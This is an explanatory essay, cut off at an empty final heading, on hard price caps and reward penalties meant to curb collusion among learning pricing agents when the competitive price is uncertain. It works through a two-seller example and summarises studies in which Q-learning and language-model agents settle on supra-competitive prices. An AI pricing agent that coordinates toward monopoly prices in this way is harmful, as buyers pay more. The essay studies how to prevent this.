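# Hard price caps and soft reward penalties for pricing agents when the competitive price is uncertain

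## Pricing agents, the competitive benchmark and the rules built on it

A pricing agent is a program that sets the price of a firm's product and revises it based on the resulting profit. Airlines and hotels have used pricing software for decades, and online sellers, petrol stations and landlords have since adopted it. Older programs follow rules written by a person, while newer ones learn by testing prices, recording the profit from each, and returning to the most profitable. Economists have worried about programs that learn since simulations showed that two of them, working for rival firms, can arrive at prices well above the competitive level without being instructed to or exchanging messages. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements between firms, which are absent in this case.

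One remedy acts on the price directly. A regulator, a platform, or the firm itself estimates the price that would prevail if the sellers competed without coordinating. This estimate is called the competitive benchmark, b. A rule then forbids the agent to price above b, or subtracts a penalty from its reward when it does. Because nobody observes the competitive price, b will often be wrong, and the rules' effects differ considerably when it is.

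### The competitive price and the monopoly price

A market small enough to work by hand will serve as the example throughout. Two sellers offer similar but not identical goods. In each period a seller's sales are

q = 11 − 2 × own price + rival's price,

and each unit costs 2 to supply. A seller that raises its price by 1 therefore loses two units of sales, one of which goes to the rival.

If a seller charges p and its rival charges r, the seller's profit is (p − 2)(11 − 2p + r). Profit peaks where its slope, 15 + r − 4p, equals zero, so the seller's best price is (15 + r)/4. If the rival charges 5, the best reply is also 5, and neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. They call 5 the one-shot Nash price because the calculation covers a single period and ignores what the rival might do later. At this price, which is the competitive price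 in the example, each seller sells 6 units at a margin of 3 and earns 18.

Now suppose one owner controls both sellers. At a common price p, each sells 11 − p units and earns (p − 2)(11 − p). This profit is highest at the monopoly price, p = 6.5, where each sells 4.5 units at a margin of 4.5 and earns 20.25, an eighth more than under competition.

Both sellers prefer 6.5 to 5, but at 6.5 each can gain by undercutting the other. The best reply to a rival at 6.5 is 5.375, which earns the undercutter 22.78 and leaves the rival with 15.19. The rival's best reply to 5.375 is about 5.09, and a few more rounds bring both prices back to 5. Two idealised types of agent are the two ends of the range from 5 to 6.5. Competing agents each choose the best price for themselves, taking the rival's price as given, and so end at 5. Coordinating agents charge 6.5, the common price that is best for them jointly.

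Most simulation research uses a different market with the same structure. Customers choose one of the two products or buy nothing, depending on price and taste, and a logit formula gives the share who make each choice. Unit cost is 1. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives the Nash and monopoly prices for this market. If s is the share of customers who buy each product, the Nash price solves p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s) and the monopoly price solves p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s). The monopoly condition uses 2s because an owner of both products keeps the sale when a customer switches between them and loses it only when the customer buys neither. The Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. About 6 percent of customers buy nothing at the Nash price, compared with about 27 percent at the monopoly price.

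To compare results across markets, researchers place the average price on a scale, the collusion index:

(average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

The ratio equals 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, and it can fall below 0. Some papers calculate it from profits instead of prices, which gives different values because profit changes little near the monopoly price. In the two-seller example, a common price of 6 scores 0.67 on prices and 0.89 on profits. In the logit market, a common price of 1.775 scores 0.67 on prices and about 0.87 on profits. Two studies of the same prices can therefore report values about 0.2 apart.

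### How learned prices come to lie in between

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave the standard demonstration in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They placed two agents in the logit market and trained them with Q-learning, an early and simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward.

A Q-learning agent keeps a table. Each row stands for a situation, here the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last period. Each column stands for a price the agent could charge now. Each cell holds a running estimate of the profit, present and future, that this price brings in that situation. With 15 possible prices the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. In every period the agent finds the row for the current situation and charges the price with the highest entry, except that it sometimes picks at random, nearly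 always at first and hardly ever towards the end. The market returns a profit, and the agent updates the one cell it used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest value in the next row).

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor δ, set at 0.95, determines how much later profit counts. The table does not describe demand, costs or the rival's intentions. The market affects the agent only through the profit figure, so a rule that alters that figure can change what the agent learns.

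Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and varied the learning rate and the amount of random exploration over a wide grid. Average profits settled between 70 and 90 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. In a representative setting, they settled 85 percent of the way with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. As the theory of collusion predicts, most of the gain disappeared when the agents gave little weight to the future or had no memory of past prices, which left them unable to respond to a rival's price cut.

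Calvano and colleagues took trained pairs of agents and forced one agent in each pair to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and both prices returned to their earlier levels over the next five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the agent that cut first earned less profit than it would have by keeping its price unchanged. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to punish price cuts, and that this punishment kept prices up.

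Two objections followed, one about how long the agents took to learn and one about whether punishment made price cuts unprofitable. Q-learning is slow because it updates one cell of its table at a time and must visit each cell many times. At the midpoint of the grid, the agents needed 850,000 periods on average, close to a century if prices change every hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced the table with soft actor-critic, a method in which neural networks estimate values and choose from a continuous range of prices, so that one observation also informs the estimates for nearby prices. These agents reached high prices in about 50,000 periods, or some six years of hourly pricing. The prices were lower than in the earlier work, with a mean profit gain of about 30 percent and a range from 10 to 60 percent. Only 36 percent of the forced price cuts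 that Frick tested were unprofitable for the agent that made them. The rest increased that agent's profit, though usually by a few hundredths of a percent. Frick also mentions a third algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, that passed an 80 percent profit gain within about 5,000 periods by pricing high whatever the rival did.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) posed a sharper challenge in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They retrained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the same market and found the same high prices, with a price index of 0.67. They also confirmed that a one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. They then switched learning off to test what triggers the apparent punishment. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, when they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, a move that would suit a cartel, the rival cut its price just as it had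 after an undercut. In nine pairs out of ten, the agents returned to the same prices from every possible starting point, and therefore after any disturbance.

The authors ran two further tests of whether threats sustain the price. First, they computed each agent's best possible plan against its partner's fixed strategy, allowing for the partner's reactions over many periods. This plan raised profit by 17.5 percent on average, and in all but one pair, at least one agent could gain. Second, they matched agents from different training runs, and the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They interpret these results to mean that prices stay high because the agents have stopped experimenting and never discover more profitable moves.

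This is strong evidence against a deterrent threat in these agents, but it covers only tabular Q-learning in one market. Some of the gap also comes from the length of training. In five pairs trained to the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan was 10.4 percent. Frick's results do not rule out real punishment in a minority of runs with a more modern method. Nobody in the dispute doubts the prices that the agents reached.

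High prices can also arise when sellers have no way to punish each other. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study sellers that fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, leave out the rival's price, and charge the most profitable price on that curve. In the two-seller example, a seller that raises its price by 1 loses two units of sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only one if the rival's price also rises by 1. If the two prices move together, a seller that ignores its rival therefore estimates its demand as 11 − p, and the best price on that curve is 6.5, the monopoly price. Baek and colleagues prove that this correlation can arise on its own even when both sellers start with independent random prices, provided that those prices are similar and lie on the same side of the Nash price. Their simulations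 of the Greater Boston rental market showed the same pattern.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because researchers rarely see the pricing software. The best-known study, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, covers German petrol stations. According to Frick, it found that margins rose by almost a third where nearby competitors had both adopted pricing algorithms and did not change significantly where only one had. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on language models as sellers, cites other work in which one firm's adoption of faster pricing technology raises prices for every seller. A high price therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agents have learned to collude.

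### What the benchmark stands for, and how it goes wrong

A rule that limits prices can be applied without deciding why they are high, but it requires a benchmark to compare them with. The simplest benchmark is marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Price equals marginal cost in textbook competition among many sellers of an identical good, but not when products differ and sellers are few. In the two-seller example, the competitive price is 5 and the cost is 2; in the logit market, the Nash price is 47 percent above cost. Even without coordinating, these sellers have market power, meaning that each can charge more than cost without losing all its customers. A rule based on marginal cost would treat their competitive prices as overcharges, and if they charged only marginal cost, they would have nothing left to pay for fixed expenses such as premises or research.

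The one-shot Nash price avoids this fault because it allows each seller the margin it could earn by itself. From here on, "competitive price" means this price. The difficulty is computing it. In the two-seller example this takes one line, but only because costs and demand are known. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, recalls a general result from computer science that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in reasonable time in every two-player game. Realistic markets are also more complex than the example. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, point out that a test which needs all the Nash equilibria of a power market limits how realistic the model of that market can be. They add that high profits can have causes unrelated to coordination, so profit alone is a poor guide to the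 competitive level.

A third candidate is a benchmark based on the seller's own past prices, for instance an average of those it offered in periods when competition seemed to work. Electricity markets include benchmarks of this kind among their reference levels. The regulator does not need a model of demand to calculate one, but past prices reflect any market power the seller had at the time, and agents can shift the average if their current prices are included in it.

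Whichever candidate the rule-maker picks, the estimate will miss. The benchmark error is the estimate minus the true competitive price, so it is negative when the benchmark is too low. For a seller with unit cost c and a demand intercept A (the 11 in the example), the competitive price is

(A + 2c)/3,

and this formula shows how mistakes about the market turn into mistakes about the price.

The first source of uncertainty is the seller's cost, which the seller knows and the regulator usually does not. In the two-seller example, where the unit cost is 2, the regulator would set the benchmark at 4 if it assumed a cost of 0.5 and at 6 if it assumed 3.5. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) examines the problem of overestimated costs in audits of pricing algorithms. The audit it studies passes a seller whose prices would have been close to the best available under some plausible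 cost. In simulation, algorithms reached prices above the competitive level that looked competitive for a seller with higher costs. Similarly, a regulator in the two-seller example who cannot rule out a cost of 3.5 cannot tell whether a price of 6 is collusive or competitive. The paper suggests investigating the seller and its market more closely to narrow the range of plausible costs.

Demand also shifts after the regulator makes its estimate. If the intercept rises from 11 to 14, the competitive price rises from 5 to 6, and a benchmark left at 5 is too low by 1. If it falls to 8, the same benchmark is too high by 1. A stale benchmark is therefore strictest when goods are scarce or costs have jumped, and most lenient in a slump. A new seller also makes an old benchmark more lenient. In the logit market, Garra finds that adding a third participant with randomly chosen prices lowers the Nash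 price from about 1.47 to 1.38.

The demand model may have the wrong form. If a regulator fits sales only to a seller's own price, leaving out the rival's price as Baek and colleagues describe, while the two sellers' prices move together, the estimated demand curve will be 11 − p. The resulting benchmark will be 6.5, which is the monopoly price, not the competitive one. This error is especially likely with data from a market that already has a collusion problem, since parallel pricing is part of that problem.

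The two-seller example uses three test benchmarks: 4 (too low), 5 (correct) and 6 (too high). An error of 1 is a fifth of the competitive price and two thirds of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. That is a large error, but a cost estimate that is off by 1.5 is enough to cause it.

### The rules as changes to the reward

With a benchmark in hand, the rule-maker can rewrite what the agent learns from. The shaped reward is profit minus a penalty that depends on how far the price lies above b:

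shaped reward = profit − penalty(p − b), with no penalty when p is at or below b.

The agent does not need to know that the rule exists. Garra tested a penalty of this kind on sellers run by a large language model, and those agents saw only their profit after the penalty.

The penalty could target retaliation instead of the price level. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, subtract a penalty that grows with the difference between an agent's behaviour after its rival cooperates and its behaviour after the rival defects. This can work without an estimate of the competitive price, which is a real advantage given the errors above. But it does not penalise a seller that prices high whatever its rival does, and Frick's fastest learners were sellers of that sort. Penalties on the price level apply to these sellers but depend on b.

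The main shapes are these, with π for profit and max(0, x) meaning x when x is positive and zero otherwise.

| Rule | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Hard cap | π if p ≤ b; prices above b are impossible or worthless to the agent |
| Linear penalty | π − k × max(0, p − b) |
| Convex penalty (quadratic) | π − h × max(0, p − b)² |
| Tolerance band with a linear penalty | π − k × max(0, p − b − w) |
| Fixed charge above a tolerance band | π if p ≤ b + w; π − F if p > b + w |

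The constants k, h and F set how severe the rule is, and w is the width of the tolerance band, the margin above the benchmark within which no penalty applies. A hard cap can also have a band, which raises the limit to b + w. A rule's threshold is the price at which it takes effect, which is b if there is no band and b + w if there is.

At that point, a linear penalty abruptly changes the slope of the shaped reward but not its level, which economists call a kink. A fixed charge makes the reward drop by F, which they call a notch. A quadratic penalty produces neither, because its rate starts at zero and rises with the distance from b. Some penalties also depend on past overcharges. Garra's multiplies the overcharge a seller has accumulated over past periods by a probability of detection, so an old overcharge can still reduce the reward after the price has come down.

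In the two-seller example, each seller incurs a penalty every period that depends only on its own price, not on its rival's price or the number of units it sells. A competing agent therefore takes its rival's price r as given and chooses its own price p to maximise (p − 2)(11 − 2p + r) minus its penalty. Coordinating agents choose the common price p that maximises (p − 2)(11 − p) minus the penalty each incurs at that price.

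## Hard price caps

A hard cap, unlike the penalties, has no severity constant to tune, so its effect depends on the level of the cap and, for learning agents, on how the programmer implements it.

### The price under a cap

In the two-seller example, each seller's profit at a common price rises until that price reaches 6.5. Coordinating agents therefore charge the cap, which is 4, 5 or 6 in the three test benchmarks. A competing agent charges the lower of (15 + r)/4 and b, where r is the rival's price and b is the cap. With the cap at 5 or 6, competing agents end at 5 as before. With the cap at 4, the best reply to a rival charging 4 would be 4.75, so both sellers stay at the cap.

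| Cap | Benchmark error | Coordinating agents: price (profit each) | Competing agents: price (profit each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 4 (14) | 4 (14) |
| 5 | 0 | 5 (18) | 5 (18) |
| 6 | +1 | 6 (20) | 5 (18) |
| none | | 6.5 (20.25) | 5 (18) |

A cap binds when the agents would charge more without it. Any error in the benchmark then shifts the price by the same amount, so raising the estimate by 0.1 raises the price by 0.1. For coordinating agents, this holds for every benchmark up to 6.5. For competing agents, it holds only when the estimate is too low, because a cap above 5 does not affect them. If the estimate is right, both types charge 5, so the rule-maker does not need to know which type it faces.

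A cap that is too low helps buyers at first but can harm them later by causing sellers to leave the market. Under a cap of 4, buyers pay less than the competitive price, and each seller sells 7 units instead of 6. But each seller's profit falls from 18 to 14 per period. A seller with fixed expenses of 15 would survive at the competitive price but lose money under the cap, and would eventually leave.

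Because the competitive price includes a margin over cost, a cap set near it can leave sellers some profit when costs rise. Suppose the unit cost rises from 2 to 3.5 while the cap stays at 5. The competitive price rises to 6, so the cap is 1 too low, but each competing seller still earns 9 per period, compared with 12.5 without the cap. Sellers stop supplying only when the cost exceeds 5. If the cap were just above marginal cost, a small rise in cost would stop supply.

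### Removing the forbidden prices

These figures apply to agents that have already found their best price. A learning agent has to find it from the profits it observes, which depend on how the program enforces the cap. The program can remove prices above the cap from the agent's options, lower an excessive price to the cap before it reaches the market, or leave the price unchanged and block the agent's sales.

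Removing forbidden prices from an agent's options is called action masking. In a Q-learning table, it deletes the columns for those prices. If a cap leaves two agents six of their 15 prices, each table shrinks from 3,375 cells to 216, and the agents need far fewer periods to visit every cell. Agents built on neural networks often give each price a score and convert the scores into probabilities. A mask sets the probability of a forbidden price to zero and rescales the rest. The agent never picks that price, so the price doesn't affect the updates either. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) showed that these updates remain mathematically valid. Its masked agents also continued to perform well as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents that received a negative reward for each invalid action sometimes struggled to find even their first reward.

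Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why learning without a mask goes badly. Because a neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, lowering the probability of an action that is invalid now also lowers it in situations not yet encountered, including those where the action would be valid. They prove that, with n actions, the probability of such an action the first time it is valid is at most e^(−K)/n, where K grows with every update. The proof requires that the action is always worse than some valid alternative and that the network represents the two situations in overlapping ways. A bonus for random behaviour keeps the probability from falling below some floor, but it slows learning.

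The experiments behind this result used video games, in which the rarely valid actions are things like descending a staircase. In pricing, a price can be rarely valid because the benchmark moves. Suppose b has been 5 for a long time and a jump in demand raises it to 6. An agent that learned by trial that 5.8 earns nothing may almost never try 5.8, even though the rule now permits it. A masked agent has not learned this, because the mask kept it from trying 5.8 while b was 5.

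Agents trained with a mask can fail when it is removed. Zabounidis and colleagues found that the performance of game-playing agents collapsed without the mask, because training had not taught the network which actions were valid. When they also trained the network to predict validity and used its predictions in place of the true mask, the score was 43.2, against 43.9 with the true mask. The 2020 paper, however, reported that its agents still behaved usefully after the mask was removed. A similar problem could arise for a pricing agent when a regulator lifts or suspends a cap. A Q-learning table still holds its initial values for prices above the cap, so the agent's first choices after the cap ends are poor evidence of what it would have learned without one.

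### Clipping to the limit

With clipping, the agent may choose any price, but the program lowers any price above the cap b to b. If the cap is 6, then 6.5, 7 and 9 all become 6 and earn the same profit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They prove that an accurate value estimate must be flat beyond the limit, so an agent that improves by following the estimate's slope has no slope to follow there. In an illustration with a simulated quadrotor, 50 updates failed to bring the agent's intended action back into the permitted range, and the clipped action was not the best permitted one. An inaccurate estimate can help because its errors leave some slope.

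The harm to prices depends on the benchmark error. With the cap at 5 or below, the cap is the best price for both types of agent, so it does not matter if an agent keeps asking for 8. With the cap at 6, it does matter. If the rival charges 6, the best reply is 5.25, which earns 21.13. An agent that asks for 8 is held to 6 and earns 20, and it would earn the same by asking for 7.9 or 8.1, so it stays at the cap unless its exploration reaches below 6. Two such agents would charge 6 without coordinating, and an observer could not distinguish them from agents that had colluded.

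*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents learning to balance a pole on a cart while a filter replaced unsafe actions with safe ones. Four of ten runs never learned, scoring between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136. In one of the failed runs, the filter mapped 55 percent of the action range to a single action, and the agent's value estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

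The usual remedy is a small penalty on the gap between the intended and the executed action, often its square. Unlike the penalties defined earlier, it applies to the price the agent asked for, which never reaches a customer. It serves only to restore a slope that leads back to the permitted range. In the pole-balancing task, all four stalled runs recovered when this penalty had a weight of 0.3, but one recovered only partially when the weight was 1. Markgraf and colleagues found that such penalties helped in most of their tasks but slightly hurt one type of agent in a navigation task, where the best permitted actions lay close to the limit, much as they do for a pricing agent under a binding cap.

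Clipping also distorts learning in agents that draw their actions from a bell curve, which has no upper end. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018) pointed out that standard methods compute their updates as if no clipping had happened, and offered a correction that makes the updates less noisy. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined a simulated walker with 80 muscles and found that 89 percent of its executed actions were within 5 percent of a bound. The centre of the bell curve was itself outside the permitted range in 82 percent of cases, so random variation was not the only cause. The common practice of rewarding an agent for randomness measured before the limit applies also contributed. With a smooth limit in place of clipping, 71 percent of actions were near a bound under this practice, 30 percent with no such reward, and 19 percent when the reward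 counted only the randomness left in the executed action. A cluster of prices at a cap can therefore come from the design of the learner as well as from the profits on offer, which complicates any test for bunching.

A programmer can avoid most of this by drawing prices from a distribution that ends at the cap, which is the continuous counterpart of a mask. The Koopman study used such a distribution for one of its two learning methods. Replacing it with a bell curve lowered the average score on pole balancing from 136 to 58.

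### Withholding the sales

Masking and clipping require access to the agent's software. A platform that hosts many sellers does not have this access, but it can decide which offers buyers see. Under exclusion from sale, a seller can post any price but sells nothing if that price is above the cap.

Under exclusion, the agent learns about the cap from lost sales. Each price it tries above the cap earns nothing for that period, whereas under clipping it would have earned the profit at the cap. The reward is again flat above the cap, this time at zero, so an agent that starts well above the cap and adjusts its price in small steps can't tell which way to move. Exclusion also meets the first condition in the proof by Zabounidis and colleagues, because a price that earns nothing is worse than any permitted price above cost. A neural-network agent may therefore be slow to use higher prices after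 the cap rises.

When the cap is below cost, exclusion has the advantage of letting a seller avoid a loss. In the two-seller example with a cap of 1.5, an agent that must choose from permitted prices sells 9.5 units at that price and loses 4.75 per period, unless the programmer has added the option of not selling. Under exclusion, the agent can post a price above the cap and sell nothing, but if both sellers do this, buyers have nobody to buy from.

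Amazon has applied price caps to independent sellers in Germany, though not to prevent collusion. According to the Bundeskartellamt (2025), the German competition authority, Amazon calculates these changing caps from current and past offers on its site and from prices elsewhere. Amazon removes offers that it classes as pricing errors. It keeps offers with "significantly high" or "uncompetitive" prices out of the Buy Box, the prominent panel through which shoppers can order a product, and shows them less in search results. Sometimes no seller meets the cap and the Buy Box does not appear. In the authority's preliminary view, strict caps often left sellers unable to cover their costs and at risk of having to leave the marketplace.

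In February 2026 the authority prohibited the scheme except in cases such as price gouging. According to Linklaters' *Amazon's price control scheme prohibited*, even then Amazon may not reduce an offer's visibility in the Buy Box on price alone and must also consider factors such as stock and delivery speed. Amazon told Retail Insight Network that it would appeal. The objections about opaque caps and uncovered costs would also apply to a neutral regulator, but the objection that Amazon competes with the sellers whose prices it limits would not.

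### A platform that learns its own threshold

*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) tests exclusion directly on pricing agents. Two Q-learning sellers compete in the logit market, each with a unit cost of 1. In each period the platform sets a price threshold, displays every seller whose price is at or below it, and hides the rest. The platform is also a learning agent, and its reward is consumer surplus, the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay.

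The first proof shows that a suitable threshold exists. The threshold is c + η, slightly above the sellers' cost c. A seller that charges more than this earns nothing because buyers never see it, and a seller that charges exactly c earns nothing because it has no margin. If the threshold is below the one-shot Nash price, each seller's profit rises with its own price up to the threshold, so the only equilibrium is for every seller to charge exactly c + η. If the threshold is above the Nash price, the only equilibrium is the Nash price. Since a single round has one equilibrium, so does any game with a fixed, finite number of rounds. As η shrinks, the price approaches cost and consumer surplus approaches its maximum.

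Pricing agents do not usually know when their game will end, and theory allows many more outcomes in games without a known end. This makes little difference when the cap is below the Nash price, because the cap is then the best price the sellers could all charge and they gain nothing by coordinating. When the cap is above the Nash price, sellers can gain by coordinating. In the two-seller example, a cap of 6 leaves competing agents at 5 but lets coordinating agents reach 6, and the proof does not rule out a price of 6 in a game without a known end.

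Brero and colleagues let each seller choose among five equally spaced prices: 0.95, 1.24, 1.53, 1.81 and 2.1. The platform fixed a rule, the sellers learned under it for 50,000 periods, and the platform collected its reward over 30 more periods before revising the rule. This cycle repeated for 50 million periods in all. In each of ten runs, the platform ended up displaying both sellers, and both charged the lowest price that covered their cost. Consumer surplus came close to the grid's maximum of slightly above 0.94. The logit formula gives about 0.72 at the Nash price and 0.33 at the monopoly price, so the gain over unregulated collusion is large. The learned thresholds also outperformed two rules from earlier research that display only one seller, chosen by price. They worked equally well when the platform could not see the sellers' internal tables, and when customers' attachment to particular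 products was stronger or weaker.

Two features of the set-up limit what follows from this success. After 50,000 periods the sellers still chose prices at random about 60 percent of the time, and the researchers switched the randomness off before measuring. The sellers in the study by Calvano and colleagues typically took 850,000 periods to settle. More importantly, a threshold between 1.24 and 1.53 leaves a seller with a cost of 1 only one price that is both visible and profitable. The experiment shows convincingly that Q-learning agents find that price, but it is a weak test of whether a threshold can break up coordination, because the agents have no other visible, profitable price to coordinate on.

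The target price of 1.24 is also well below the competitive (Nash) price of 1.47. At that price, by the logit formula, each seller earns about half of its profit under competition. The platform's reward does not include sellers' profit, so the platform pushes the limit towards marginal cost, where sellers have the least margin to absorb rising costs.

When Brero and colleagues then raised the sellers' cost from 1 to 1.38 and to 1.67, a platform that had learned a fixed threshold produced zero consumer surplus. With a cost of 1.38, a seller loses 0.14 on every unit if it charges 1.24, and the platform hides it from buyers if it charges 1.53. The model predicts this failure for any cap below cost. A fixed threshold just above 1.53 would have kept sellers with a cost of 1.38 in business, so the result doesn't show that every fixed threshold fails. By the logit formula, surplus at the original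 cost would still have been at least 0.67 under that threshold, as long as both sellers priced within it. Allowing for a cost of 1.67 would require a threshold that admits a price of 1.81, which lowers the guaranteed surplus to about 0.41. A higher threshold thus leaves more room for cost increases but guarantees consumers less, and the rule-maker has to choose it without knowing the costs.

### Thresholds that respond to quoted prices

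The platform in these experiments could also learn a threshold that depends on the prices the two sellers have just quoted, so it can treat the same price differently depending on the other seller's quote. If both sellers quote 1.53, their costs may have risen, and the platform can display both. If one quotes 1.24 and the other 1.81, the lower quote suggests that costs have not risen, and the platform can hide the higher-priced seller.

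Flexibility alone did not make the rule robust, because sellers in training soon settled on the lowest profitable price and the platform had no reason to learn a sensible response to other quotes. Brero and colleagues therefore had the sellers quote random prices from the grid with 40 percent probability in each period that counted towards the platform's reward. Hiding both sellers gives buyers nothing, so the platform learned to display sellers at many price combinations where it had previously hidden both.

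With this training, the price-dependent rule performed much better at the higher costs. It displayed sellers whose prices were high because their costs were high, and it still substantially curbed collusion at the original cost. The fixed threshold, given the same training, again produced zero surplus at the new costs. According to Brero and colleagues, no single threshold offered a good compromise between strictness at a cost of 1 and tolerance of unexpected prices.

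The flexible rule gives up the certainty of the strict one. The proof of a unique equilibrium applies to a constant threshold near cost, and a rule that allows higher prices in some circumstances gives sellers a reason to create those circumstances. If two sellers both quote 1.53, the platform cannot tell whether their costs have risen or they are colluding. The tests showed no sign that the agents exploited this on a large scale, but the tests covered only two sellers, five prices and two alternative costs, both higher than the original.

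### Sellers that commit to output first

In the cases so far, a lower cap increases sales as long as it stays above cost. This assumes that sellers can supply whatever buyers demand at the posted price, but many have to choose their stock or capacity in advance. Earle, Schmedders and Tatur (2007) showed in *On Price Caps Under Uncertainty* that a lower cap can reduce these sellers' output.

In this model, one or more identical firms each choose a quantity before they know how strong demand will be. Each unit costs c to produce. Demand then becomes known, and the goods sell at the market-clearing price or the cap, whichever is lower. If demand were certain, lowering the cap towards c would raise output and welfare, as in the textbook result. When demand is uncertain and varies continuously over a range, lowering a cap that is already close to c reduces both, unless output is already zero.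 As the cap approaches c, firms produce only what a competitive market would supply at the weakest possible demand. If there is any chance that demand will be too weak to justify production, a cap close enough to c stops production.

Earle and colleagues give an example with one firm, a unit cost of 10 and a demand curve θ − Q, where Q is output and θ lies between 10 and 20, most likely near 15. With a cap of 10.3, the firm produces 2.02 units. The cap binds 89 percent of the time, and an extra unit then earns 0.3. When demand is too weak for the cap to bind, an extra unit generally reduces profit because it lowers the price of every unit. At 2.02 units, the expected gain and loss balance. Lowering the cap by 1 percent, to 10.2, reduces the gain by a third but leaves the loss unchanged, so the firm cuts output by a tenth, to 1.81 units. The lower cap also binds slightly more often, which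 encourages output, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point, too little to matter.

The problem extends beyond caps near cost. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Earle and colleagues prove that for any range of binding caps, and almost any pattern of uncertainty, output does not rise steadily as the cap falls. Average prices can even rise. Even if firms can throw away unsold goods, the results still hold, provided that firms cannot recover the full cost of production. But the results depend on demand varying continuously. In a second example, where demand takes only two values, a lower cap increases output as usual.

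This matters for pricing agents when a firm orders stock or schedules capacity before the agent sets the price. The agent may obey the cap while the firm responds to it by ordering less. A cap that moved with demand would avoid part of the problem, since the textbook result holds again once demand is known, but only if the firm could rely on that adjustment when ordering.

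## Linear penalties

A linear penalty leaves every price available and subtracts k from the agent's reward for each unit of price above the benchmark b. The agent prices above b whenever the extra profit exceeds the penalty. If k is large enough, the penalty has the same effect as a hard cap at b. With a smaller k, the agent's price depends much less on whether b is an accurate estimate of the competitive price.

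### The critical slope

At a common price p, each coordinating agent in the two-seller example earns (p − 2)(11 − p), and a small price increase adds profit at a rate of 13 − 2p. At p = 5 this rate is 3. Suppose that b is 5. If k is above 3, the first step above the benchmark costs more than it earns, and later steps are worse because the rate falls as the price rises. The agents stop at 5, as they would under a cap. If k is below 3, they keep raising the price until 13 − 2p has fallen to k, which happens at

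p = (13 − k)/2.

The benchmark b does not appear in this formula. Once the agents' prices are above b, its level affects their total penalty but not whether a further price increase is worthwhile.

The critical slope is the rate of gain at the benchmark. For coordinating agents it is 13 − 2b, or 5, 3 and 1 at benchmarks of 4, 5 and 6. For a competing agent that charges p while its rival charges r, the rate of gain is 15 + r − 4p. When both agents charge b, this equals 15 − 3b, which is 3 at a benchmark of 4 and 0 at a benchmark of 5. At a benchmark of 6 it is negative, so each agent would rather cut its price and the penalty has no effect. If the benchmark is below 5 and k is below the critical slope, competing agents settle at a price of 5 − k/3.

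| Benchmark | Coordinating agents, k = 2 | Coordinating agents, k = 4 | Competing agents, k = 2 | Competing agents, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.33 | 4 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

With k = 4, five of the six prices match those under a hard cap. The exception is coordinating agents facing a benchmark of 4, where the critical slope is 5. With k = 2, three of the six prices are higher than under the hard cap, and the other three are the same.

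### What a weak penalty protects against

With k = 2, competing agents never charge less than 4.33, however low the benchmark is. A hard cap of 1 would stop trade because it is below the unit cost of 2, but with a penalty benchmark of 1 the price stays at 4.33. In general, the penalty makes competing agents charge at most k/3 less than the competitive price.

This protection leaves some overpricing. Coordinating agents never charge less than 6.5 − k/2, so with k = 2 they charge 5.5 even when the benchmark is correct, a third of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Raising k by 1 lowers this minimum by 0.5, but a bad estimate can then push competing agents' prices a further 0.33 below the competitive price.

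At k = 3, coordinating agents charge 5 for any benchmark of 5 or less. A rule-maker certain of facing such agents could choose this slope and deliberately set a low benchmark, because setting it too low would not change the price. But with a benchmark of 4, the same rule would push competing agents' prices down to 4. A correct hard cap works for both types of agent, whereas a slope that corrects for a low benchmark works only for coordinating agents.

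A linear penalty improves on a cap only when the benchmark is too low. When the benchmark is too high, no slope helps. If it is set at 6, for example, coordinating agents charge 6 when the slope k is at least 1 and more than 6 when k is smaller.

Whether a firm can cover its fixed expenses also depends on whether anyone collects the penalty. With a benchmark of 4 and k = 2, each competing firm earns a profit of 15.56 and incurs a penalty of 0.67. If the penalty exists only in the agent's training signal, the firm keeps 15.56 and can cover fixed expenses of 15, which it could not do under a cap of 4. If a regulator collects the penalty as a fine, the firm keeps 14.89 and loses money.

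Garra cites an antitrust model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which fixed fines alone do not change a cartel's long-run price. The price falls when the multiple used to calculate damages rises or when detection becomes more likely. Damages grow with the overcharge, like a linear penalty, while a fixed fine is the same at every cartel price.

### Setting the slope without knowing the profits

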